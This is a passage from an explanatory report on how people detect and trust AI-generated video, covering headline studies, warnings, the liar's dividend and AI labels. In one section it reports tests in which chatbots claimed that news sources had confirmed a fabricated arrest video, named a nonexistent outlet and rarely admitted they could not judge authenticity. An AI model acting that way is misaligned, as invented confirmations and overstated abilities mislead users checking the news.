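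During the year of the study, the odds that the forum would call a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month, while its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

A few comments are much weaker evidence than a long discussion. When Elmas took a majority vote of the comments that gave reasons, the majority was right in 85% of the 27 threads with four or more such comments and 45% of the 20 threads with exactly three, though these samples are small. Unlike ordinary comment sections, the forum requires anyone who calls an item AI-made to explain why.

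### Agreement with existing beliefs

The best evidence on prior beliefs comes from studies of headlines. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries who rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference.

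Pfänder and Altay also found that people erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Suppose people rate news on a scale where true news should get 1 and false news 0. If they give true news an average rating of 0.60 and false news 0.36, they are off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news, a slight lean towards doubt. Across all the studies, this lean averaged 0.32 standard deviations.

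Political agreement affected this lean (response bias, in signal detection terms) much more than it affected discernment (sensitivity). In the 14 papers that varied political agreement, people separated true from false headlines about equally well whether or not the headlines suited their side, but their lean towards doubt was 0.78 standard deviations greater for headlines that didn't. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they disagree with, but not too gullible about news they like. The second part is less certain, because people did lean slightly towards believing news that suited their side, and that result only just missed statistical significance.

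Political loyalty can also change how a source affects people's judgment of a story. Vaccari and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Tsang in which people in Hong Kong read a WhatsApp story about the police handling of protests against an extradition bill. Naming a pro-opposition outlet as the source affected how false the story seemed only among people who supported the bill.

The general lean towards doubt depends partly on which news items researchers choose. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites, which may select claims that are unusually easy to doubt. Three papers, with 10,170 American participants in total, instead used fresh headlines collected automatically. Their participants were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards belief. Headlines with pictures also produced more doubt than text alone.

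These results don't apply directly to AI-made video, because judging whether a claim is true differs from judging whether a camera recorded a scene. People can check a headline against what they know about politics or medicine, but a silent five-second clip of a street contains no claim to check. This may be why people do well on headlines and poorly on video, although the studies measured performance in different ways.

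### Ease of viewing

Another possible cue is processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. In studies of text and audio, people have tended to find information more believable when it is easy to process, perhaps because it feels familiar. *Is Seeing Believing?* reports three experiments from 2023 that tested whether this also applies to video. American participants watched an unknown presenter give a short lecture about viruses.

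In one experiment, with 333 people, laying a moving, semi-transparent copy of the video over the original lowered ratings of how easy it was to watch from 87 to 57 out of 100, and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In another, with 355 people, neither milder visual distortion nor poorer sound significantly lowered credibility. The last, with 365 people, replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with AI versions. Only replacing both significantly lowered credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64, though people found that version about as easy to watch as the original.

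Fluency can't fully explain the drop in credibility, because credibility fell when ease of processing did not. Suspicion is a better candidate, since in all three experiments people who thought the video had been altered also found it less credible. More than half of those who saw the synthetic face and voice thought the video had been altered, yet the group's average credibility rating stayed well above the middle of the scale. Some may have reasoned that an artificial presenter can still describe measles accurately.

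The fakes of 2023 had visible flaws that current generators often avoid, so polish may now be the more important cue. In *What Looks Good and Familiar Seems Real* (2025), an experiment in China, viewers found videos more real when they rated the technical quality higher or found the content more familiar. Higher perceived quality was associated with better accuracy on real videos and worse accuracy on synthetic ones, as expected if polish makes people more likely to answer "real". However, the viewers rated the quality themselves, so believing that a video was real may have raised their rating. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the definition of the video directly, and found that high-definition deepfakes deceived people more.

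### What people do to check a doubtful item

People who are suspicious of a post can look for evidence outside it. In 2025 the Reuters Institute asked people what they would usually do to check an important item of online news that they suspected was false. According to the institute's *Our podcast* (2025), 38% said they would go to a news source they trust, 35% to an official source such as a government website, and 33% to a search engine, with more than one answer allowed. The institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that 13% didn't know what they would do.

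Under-35s were about as likely as older people to say they would check with trusted news sources, but more likely to also name other users' comments, social media and chatbots. People with little formal education and people who couldn't say where they stood politically were much less likely to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. Of those who couldn't say where they stood politically, 29% didn't know how they would check.

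Checking a video with a trusted source works only if that source is reliable. The news brands Americans named most often were CNN and Fox News, whose audiences differ politically. If two people checked the same clip, one with each channel, they could both become more certain of their views and disagree more than before.

These answers describe what people imagine they would do, and the Reuters Institute warns that many of us overestimate how often and how thoroughly we check. The Reddit forum gives some idea of what people actually do. Elmas used language models to classify 10,745 comments that gave reasons for a verdict. Commenters cited something visible or audible in the item in 70.5% of these comments and argued from whether the scene was plausible in 20.7%. They had traced the item to its source in only 3.9%, for example with a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture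 online.

That figure is surprisingly low for people who authenticate media in their free time, but it is probably an underestimate. Elmas suggests that the forum's rules against giving away answers discouraged people from tracing sources, but those rules apply only to posts that challenge members to guess, which made up about one in eight. The way Elmas selected comments may matter more. Elmas kept only comments that connected a verdict to a reason with a word such as "because", which would miss someone who just posted a link to the original.

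Of the summaries of whole discussions, 20.6% mentioned a traced source. One person who finds the original can settle the matter for everyone else. Tracing also seems to protect genuine material from being mistaken for AI. Commenters who had traced a source called the item AI-made in 32% of cases, compared with 53% among all comments.

### Chatbots as checkers

Some people ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and that a third of those users, or about 3% of all respondents, ask for this kind of assessment. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

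In an experiment in which 1,000 people judged political headlines, *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found that ChatGPT's assessments influenced people more than labels describing an outlet's political bias or counts of likes, shares and comments did.

At the start of 2026, chatbots were too unreliable at identifying AI-generated video to deserve that influence. In January, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used Sora to make 20 videos based on false claims. It asked three chatbots about each video, once with "is this real" and once with "is this AI-generated". With the visible Sora watermark removed, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. With the watermark in place, the failure rates fell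 to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini.

The chatbots rarely acknowledged that they could not reliably identify AI-generated videos. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, although OpenAI's head of communications confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated. Gemini could recognise images from Google's own generator by detecting an invisible watermark, but this did not help with videos from other companies.

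All 20 videos in the test were fake, so the test doesn't measure how often the chatbots would reject real footage. The companies have since replaced the models, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better than guessing on the hardest fakes in the crisis-footage test by Liang and colleagues.

A chatbot could help without judging the picture, by searching for independent reports of the event, but NewsGuard found failures here too. When it made a fake video of an American immigration officer arresting a six-year-old child, ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources had confirmed the event. Grok attributed another fake to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. An invented confirmation is worse than a wrong guess about the pixels because it looks like outside evidence. Users need to open the reports a chatbot cites to check that they exist. Across 27 markets, 9% of people use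 chatbots for news, and 4% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources. If their answers are accurate, that is nearly half of the users.

### When a known source is good evidence

Relying on a familiar outlet is rational if the outlet is usually right and the clip really comes from it. Reasonable evidence indicates that people can identify reliable outlets. Pfänder and Altay cite research from the United States and Europe in which the public's trust ratings of news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings. They suggest that people may protect themselves from falsehoods more by avoiding unreliable sources than by spotting the falsehoods.

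Whether a clip comes from the outlet is often harder to establish. Let e be the share of an outlet's own videos that are misleading, and s the share of videos carrying its logo that are counterfeit. If all the counterfeits are misleading, then:

P(misleading, given the logo) = s + (1 − s)e

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a broadcaster's own videos is misleading and that its website has almost no counterfeits. The risk that a clip there is misleading is then about 0.1%. If a viewer with the error rates from the DF26 test thinks the clip looks fake, they should raise that estimate only to about 0.2%, because the broadcaster's record is much stronger evidence than the viewer's visual judgment. But suppose that one in ten clips with the broadcaster's logo in a messaging group is counterfeit. The risk there is about 10%, and almost none of it depends on how careful the broadcaster is. These invented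 figures show why a logo on a forwarded clip is much weaker evidence that the clip can be trusted than finding it on the broadcaster's site.

Forgers already exploit this. In 2018 a video that seemed to show the BBC reporting a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. As Vaccari and colleagues recount, a company had made it to test how clients would react to a disaster, and the original carried a notice that it was fictional, but the copies on WhatsApp did not. The BBC had to issue a denial, and the clip spread again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the American government seized web domains that Russian agencies had used for realistic copies of Western news sites.

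Reposting can remove a video's true source. A forwarded message may not show who first posted a clip, and people copy material without a link. The viewer then has only the sender's reputation to go on, and even a sensible friend may have passed on the clip without checking it. A provenance badge could keep the source information with the file. Without one, the viewer has to check the outlet's own site or see what others report, which media literacy teachers call lateral reading.

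Even a reputable outlet can be wrong about a clip on its own site. The risk is probably highest with breaking news, when outlets may depend on footage from strangers. Viewers are more likely to believe an outlet's mistakes if it has a good reputation. A second outlet helps only if it has checked the facts itself, since five broadcasters showing the same agency clip are all relying on one source.

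## How awareness of fakes changes trust in real news

Learning how convincing AI-made video has become gives people a reason to be less trusting of clips they can't check, including real ones. In experiments, warnings about deepfakes have made people doubt real footage without making them better at spotting fakes. Politicians can exploit that doubt by calling genuine recordings fake. But doubt doesn't always drive people away from the news. In a large German experiment, readers visited their newspaper slightly more often after learning how hard AI images are to spot, even though they trusted it slightly less.

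### Why a real clip loses credibility

Suppose a stranger posts a genuine clip of a police officer hitting a protester. A viewer studies it and sees nothing wrong. At the error rates from the DF26 test, viewers accept 76% of real clips and 47.4% of fakes, so a clip that passes inspection is evidence for "real" by a factor of only 1.6. By Bayes' rule, the viewer multiplies that factor by the odds they would have given before looking:

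odds that the clip is real = [(1 − b) ÷ b] × 1.6

Here b is the share of such clips that the viewer believes to be fake. The table compares a viewer who puts b at 10% with one who has read a lot about deepfakes and puts it at 40%. The last row shows the result if the viewer then finds the clip on a careful broadcaster's own site, where a real clip is 50 times as likely to appear as a fake (an invented figure).

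| Belief that the clip is real | Viewer who expects 10% fakes | Viewer who expects 40% fakes |
|---|---|---|
| After looking closely | 94% | 71% |
| After also finding it on the broadcaster's site | 99.9% | 99% |

The clip and the viewer's eyesight are the same in both columns, so belief is 23 points lower in the second only because of what that viewer assumes about other clips. Checking the source raises belief by about 28 points for the second viewer and six for the first, which almost closes the gap. A worried viewer therefore has more reason to seek out a trusted source.

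Whether the second viewer is making a mistake depends on whether 40% is about right. Hany Farid, a deepfake detection specialist, thinks that fakes make up half of what large numbers of people see online, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). By contrast, *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from studies of what people read that the vast majority of information in the average news diet is accurate. The two claims cover different material, and much of the research on news diets predates cheap AI video. Farid's figure might be reasonable for anonymous clips in a feed, but someone who applied it to a broadcaster's website would reject a lot of accurate reporting.

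### Warnings and exposure

If a warning only raises a viewer's estimate of b, it should lower belief in real and fake clips alike. In signal detection terms, response bias should shift towards "fake" while sensitivity stays the same. Three experiments with warnings fit this prediction fairly well.

In 2020, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine, for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). Their 1,396 participants watched either the real recording or a face-swapped deepfake of it. Half saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who called it a deepfake from 24% to 35%. But the warning also made people doubt the real recording,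 and participants couldn't tell the two versions apart even with it.

A second experiment used real footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew Romney's party, so the clip would have surprised many of them. Those who saw the warning were more likely to think the clip was fake, and the warning also affected which policy positions they attributed to him.

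These results probably overstate the effect a news story about deepfakes would have. A warning directly above a video looks like a hint about that video, and the statements were chosen to be surprising.

Tulin and colleagues tested a warning less closely tied to the items people judged. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute film about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others saw a film about using the same tools to make art, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had ever happened. The disinformation film raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16%, for genuine and false items alike. A person who would otherwise have called half the items fake would therefore call about 54% of them fake. Participants' ability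 to tell genuine items from false ones was almost the same with the film (d′ of 0.14) as without it (0.12).

The evidence for even this small shift is weak. When the researchers compared the groups' response bias directly, the difference was not statistically significant. The effect did appear in an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as independent, but doing so tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

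Seeing AI-made videos may make people doubt real ones, even without a warning about fakes. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed 100 people either realistic AI-made videos or human-made ones, then showed everyone only human-made videos. Those who had first seen AI-made videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgements. They also felt less socially connected. The researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-made, so people did not have to feel tricked to become more doubtful.

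In one sense these participants reasoned well, since someone who has just watched a run of AI videos should expect more of them. They were wrong only because the researchers had changed the mix of videos. The second phase contained no fakes, so the study can't show whether the same people would also have caught more of them.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Most experiments of this kind measure only survey answers. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) also tracked what readers did. They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, where one of the four researchers works.

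Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took a short quiz that the newspaper offered by email and in a pop-up window. About 94% were subscribers. Each person was randomly assigned to one of two groups. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which picture in each pair was AI-generated: the left, the right, both or neither. They got 28% right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The control group saw real pictures, had to name the countries where they were taken, and got 88% right.

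The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.1, including trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% immediately after the quiz. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which means about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled.

In slides for a July 2026 conference, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report the same figures for concern, visits and retention, but put the fall in trust at about 0.05 standard deviations instead of the original 0.1. The two numbers seem to measure different things. The smaller one describes trust in each outlet or platform separately. The fall in an index that combines all six works out at 0.09 standard deviations, which rounds to 0.1.

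The loss of trust was tiny. The control group rated Süddeutsche Zeitung at about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3, and the quiz lowered the rating by 0.02, which is equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point.

The changes in behaviour were also modest. The 2.5% rise in visits covers only the first three days; the estimate then shrank steadily and was no longer statistically significant from the sixth day on. The difference in retention grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to just over one point after five. With roughly 3,000 tracked subscribers in each group, that is about 35 people who would otherwise have left. Still, the researchers estimate that the extra retention from the four-minute quiz is worth €456,000 a year in revenue.

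Campante and colleagues found some evidence that the results weren't caused by people feeling bad about failing a hard quiz. In the control group, people who found their own quiz hard and those who found it easy showed no difference in visits, retention, concern or trust, though they weren't randomly assigned to these two groups. The extra reading was of hard news, meaning politics and the economy. Readers didn't click on more articles about AI or sport.

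The effect on attitudes may not last. In a secondary survey of a different 1,683 people in February 2026, the quiz made no detectable difference to concern or to trust in any outlet. But this group rated Süddeutsche Zeitung at 2.997 out of 3, so its trust in the newspaper could hardly have varied.

### Why demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Readers want an accurate picture of the world, and every outlet's reporting contains some error. AI fakes add error to all outlets' reporting, but an outlet that verifies its material can prevent some of that added error.

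Suppose a careful newspaper has an error of 1 and a social feed an error of 4, in arbitrary units, and fakes then add 0.5 to the newspaper's error and 2 to the feed's. Both are now less reliable, with errors of 1.5 and 6, so a sensible reader trusts both less. But the newspaper's advantage has grown from 3 to 4.5, so a reader with half an hour for news has more reason to spend it on the newspaper. This result depends on the newspaper being good at verification. If fakes added as much error to the newspaper as to the feed, its advantage would stay at 3 while its quality fell, and in the model demand for it would fall too.

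The model is of little use to a person who has no such outlet. Nearly everyone in the experiment already paid for Süddeutsche Zeitung and gave it close to the highest rating. The best clue about other people comes from the lightest readers in the sample, who visited about once every three days. The quiz raised their concern as much as it did heavy readers', but it did not change how often they visited.

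The experiment can't show whether a weaker attachment weakens the effect. Heavy readers increased their visits by about 2%, but the estimate for light readers is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 20% rise.

Other research gives grounds for pessimism. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) reports that people who grow sceptical of news outlets turn to alternative channels, probably in part because they increasingly believe that mainstream news contains false information. A reader who already thinks the large broadcasters lie may trust a YouTuber or a Telegram channel more. That reader would follow the logic of the model exactly and end up with worse information.

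### The liar's dividend in experiments

General doubt about video is useful to anyone caught on camera. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2019. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) were the first to test it experimentally, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

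Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. The politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim appealed to uncertainty, on the lines that nobody can know what is true these days. The other blamed political opponents, to rally supporters. (The researchers invented these replies and told participants so afterwards.)

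Lying about written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the lie appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it attacked opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed.

The lie mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in support in three of the four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the midterm elections, which had just ended, had sharpened party loyalties. They also note that people knew more about deepfakes by then, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. If greater awareness explains the result, the protection that video offered in 2021 has probably weakened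 since.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

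This is weaker evidence of a liar's dividend than it appears, because an apology confirms the offence. Some of the gap must come from admitting to being drunk at work, whereas Schiff and colleagues compared their video claims with silence. The researchers' analysis supports this, since belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The participants, mostly students, also had no stake in either politician. The rise in "manipulated" ratings is still striking, because the footage was real and one sentence from an interested party was enough to cast doubt on it.

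Falsely calling a real scandal fake may gain a politician little more support than flatly denying it. Schiff and colleagues compared the two responses using written scandals and found no statistically significant difference in support. They also found that false claims of fakery did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence. In the German experiment, trust in the media was about the same whether the politician alleged a deepfake or apologised.

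### Real footage dismissed as AI

Public figures have tried to dismiss real footage as AI-generated. In 2025 a video showed someone throwing black bags out of an upstairs window at the White House. Particle News' *Trump embraces ‘blame AI’ defense as doubts over real footage spread* reports that President Trump said it was "probably AI", although the White House press team had already indicated that it was real. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might "just blame AI". Black Dot Research's *Is this video of black bags being thrown out* confirmed that the footage was genuine and showed routine maintenance. Some internet users still took Trump's remark as proof that they could trust nothing they saw online.

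In Iran, before the war that began in February 2026, a protester was filmed sitting down in the street in front of advancing armed police. The New York Times confirmed that the video was authentic, and other footage showed the scene from several angles. Government supporters dismissed it anyway, according to Metodo Viral's *AI-Fueled Disinformation*. In Nigeria, a lawmaker's office disowned a viral video, but the fact-checking organisation Dubawa found that it was not AI-generated. Some commenters accepted the office's denial and blamed the opposition, while others called the denial nonsense.

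Ordinary viewers also reject real events without prompting from a politician who stands to gain. In March 2026, social media posts claimed that an "AI video" of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proved he was dead. Loreben Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave the claim the site's lowest rating.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 paper on Sudan, uses "perceived deepfake" for material that people take to be AI-made, whether or not it is. The paper favours motivated reasoning as the explanation for the Sudanese public's reactions, meaning that people reject what they don't want to be true. This agrees with the headline studies, in which people doubted true news more when it didn't suit their side.

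Sometimes nobody can tell whether a politician who dismisses images as fake is lying. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest but didn't identify the images, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). Real and fake pictures can circulate together after such events, so Macron may well have been right about some of them. But because he didn't say which, his remark casts doubt on all of them equally.

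Courts also have to deal with claims that real recordings are fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how a commander shown on video giving an unlawful order could claim that somebody had cloned the voice. A court can at least have experts examine the file, whereas someone who makes such a claim in a social media feed doesn't have to defend it.

The cases show that people try to excuse themselves by calling real recordings fake, but they are poor evidence of how often this works. Most were documented because journalists or fact-checkers showed that the denial was false. A denial that fully succeeded would look like an ordinary story about a deepfake.

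### Does the alarm do more harm than the fakes?

Some researchers think people fear AI fakes more than the evidence warrants. *Don't Panic Yet*, an assessment of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. Tulin and colleagues describe the sceptics' main argument, that AI is unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation, but also mention newer evidence that it has increased the scale of some propaganda campaigns.

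The sceptics can also cite two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans, in which deepfake videos of politicians deceived people no more than other kinds of fake news did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. But those videos were made with 2020 technology, and recognising a fake may not undo its effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers recognised them as fake. Those clips had visible glitches that newer tools will probably remove.

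The evidence against a collapse of trust is stronger than the evidence for one. Süddeutsche Zeitung readers who failed to spot AI images lost almost none of their trust in the newspaper, and false claims that something was a deepfake did not change trust in the media. However, these were single, brief exposures, and years of repetition could have a larger effect.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose it makes people reject an extra four in every hundred clips, real and fake alike, which is about the size of the shift that Tulin and colleagues measured. In a feed of 1,000 clips with 50 fakes, people would believe two fewer fakes and reject 38 more real clips. With 500 fakes, they would believe 20 fewer fakes and reject 20 more real clips. The warning is worthwhile only if:

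harm from believing a fake ÷ harm from rejecting a real clip > (1 − b) ÷ b

Here b is the true share of fakes. If 5% of items are fake, believing a fake has to be more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting something real. At Farid's figure of 50%, it only has to be more harmful. People who disagree about whether the alarm is justified may therefore agree about the psychology and differ over how much of what people see is fake.

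Alarm about disinformation can also do political harm. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarming article about disinformation, one read an article that acknowledged the problem but explained that its reach and persuasive power seem limited, and one read nothing. The alarming article made people see disinformation as a greater threat, increased their support for heavy restrictions on online speech and lowered their satisfaction with how democracy was working, though the effects were small. The balanced article made people see disinformation as less of a threat and had neither of the other effects. The study did not test belief in particular clips, so a calmer warning might still make people doubt real footage.

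## What an AI label does to belief in the post that carries it

An AI label applies to one post, so in principle it can lower belief in that post alone, whereas general warnings about deepfakes make people doubt real and fake clips alike. In experiments, labels on misleading AI-made images modestly lower belief. They have less effect on what people say they would share, and people who accept that a video is fake may still think less of the person in it because of what it shows.

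A label protects a viewer only if the viewer notices it, believes the post less, and then relies on the post less when judging something that matters, such as whether an official took a bribe. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) likewise argues that a label's value depends on whether people notice, understand and correctly interpret it. Many experiments measure only one of noticing, belief and reliance, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether labels work.

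### Noticing the label

Laboratory warnings can be harder to miss than labels in a feed. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, the warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds before the video began. Feed labels are small, and some appear only when a person opens the post's description. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of AI labels on Instagram, 82% on YouTube and all of those on TikTok and X were directly visible on the post.

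People can miss even a visible label. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner below the image, and some said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the banner at first. More people would miss it in a crowded feed. The results average in people who never read the label, so the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger.

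### How far belief falls

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments, in October and December 2023, with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. The researchers used 14 such images in October and 29 in December. The subjects included politicians, celebrities and religious leaders. Participants first said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post. They then did an unrelated task to take their minds off the post before rating how much they believed its main claim.

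The researchers compared process labels, which describe how someone made an image, with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. On average, labels reduced belief in the post by 0.21 standard deviations in October and 0.25 in December. In December the researchers also asked about the image itself, and labels reduced its credibility by 0.34. The larger drop for the image makes sense because a claim can be true even if the picture illustrating it is invented.

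Standard deviations are hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts them to viewers out of 100. The conversion assumes that 50 of every 100 viewers would believe the post without a label, that belief follows a bell curve, and that the label shifts everyone's belief by the same amount.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Believers per 100 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
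| None | Both | 0 | 50 |
| AI-generated | October | −0.14 | 44 |
| False | October | −0.23 | 41 |
| Manipulated | October | −0.27 | 39 |
| AI-generated | December | about −0.23 | 41 |
| Misleading | December | about −0.21 | 42 |
| Misleading and altered | December | −0.28 | 39 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | December | −0.34 | 37 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the average effects and interactions the paper reports.) By this calculation, October's average effect of 0.21 would change the minds of about eight people in 100 and leave 42 still believing the post.

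In the December experiment, adding a harm warning to the AI label lowered belief by only about 0.11 more, for a combined effect of −0.34. The larger gap between that figure and the effect of the plain AI label in October (−0.14) can't be attributed to the warning alone, because the two experiments used different sets of images and different wording. The two messages seem to overlap, since their separate effects in December would add up to −0.44, but this is uncertain because the interaction for belief was not statistically significant.

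A plain AI label lowers belief in a claim, and this may be because viewers judge the post by what they think AI-made posts are usually like. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as supplying a category rather than evidence about the item. Participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues did use labels to judge truth, saying on average that every label, including the plain AI one, at least somewhat helped them understand whether the content was true. Their suspicion was justified because the researchers had chosen only misleading images, but it would be a mistake with an accurate AI-made illustration.

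In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so some of the distrust may come from unfamiliarity.

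In a Chinese study, an AI label made false posts more credible. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people short science posts in the style of the social network Weibo, some with a red notice that AI had generated the text. Lin and Zhang note that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones, so some readers may have taken the notice as a sign of competence. The researchers had also deliberately picked false posts that test readers found fairly unconvincing, which left plenty of room for credibility to rise.

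### Why sharing changes less

In the two American experiments, the plain AI label had no statistically significant effect on people's stated willingness to share a post (−0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations). The other three labels in the October experiment did reduce sharing intentions. In the December experiment, the effects on engagement were generally smaller, and many were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

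People can share a post they don't believe because they find it funny or personally relevant. Whether this means the label has failed depends on its purpose. A platform that labels all AI-made content, including harmless art, may want to inform viewers without discouraging them from sharing it. But a viewer who shares a damaging fake image despite doubting it can still expose other people to it.

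Labels also made people slightly less interested in finding out more about the post, by 0.11 standard deviations in October and 0.08 in December. These participants seem to have treated the label as settling the matter, although supporters of labelling often hope it will encourage critical thinking. All of these results come from survey answers, and people may behave differently in a real feed.

### Changing the design of the label

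Warnings can help people identify deepfakes. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that Lewis and colleagues published with the Royal Society in 2022, in which viewers who saw a content warning were about twice as likely to detect a deepfake. The experiments did not test whether viewers disregarded the fake after detecting it.

Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that varied in tone, icon and colour, position and amount of detail. The 911 participants each judged eight AI-made images, either with one of the designs or with no label. All ten designs made people more inclined to think that AI had made or altered the images. With the most effective design, the words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture, this belief averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale. But the choice of design explained less than 1% of the variation in answers.

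People most trusted a different design, a detailed description based on Content Credentials that did not mention AI. It scored 3.44 out of 5 for trust, against 3.00 for the least trusted design, though only 62 people saw it. A platform that chose its label by users' trust ratings would therefore not have chosen the one that best conveyed that AI was involved.

The study didn't measure whether people believed the posts' claims. Labels didn't significantly change how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share the images, but this is weak evidence that labels have no effect on engagement, because participants had little interest in the images even without a label. Average ratings for unlabeled images were about 1.7 out of 5 for liking and 1.5 for commenting, which left little room for a label to lower them.

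Another idea is to replace the yes-or-no label with a fuller account of how the creator used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a prototype social feed in which creators can say which AI techniques they used and why, attach the original picture and mark the altered areas. Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about the US-Iran conflict, some with real photographs and others with images made partly or wholly by AI.

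In 26 of the 135 ratings, viewers approved of the disclosure but distrusted the image, and 10 of the 15 viewers did this at least once. For an image of a world leader that its creator had openly declared to be AI-made, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5, but trust in the image's authenticity averaged 1.73. One viewer said that even when the publisher volunteers the information, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less." This is a reasonable response, since disclosing that an event was invented doesn't make it real.

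A more detailed disclosure also gives creators more chances to get it wrong. LeeYouk asked 15 creators to post a wholly AI-generated picture of an airstrike. Nine correctly described it as a simulated scene, but two called it visual enhancement and one chose audio cleanup, although the picture had no audio. The study was small and used invented scenarios, so it may point to problems with crediting but can't show how common they would be.

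### Accepting the label and still being influenced

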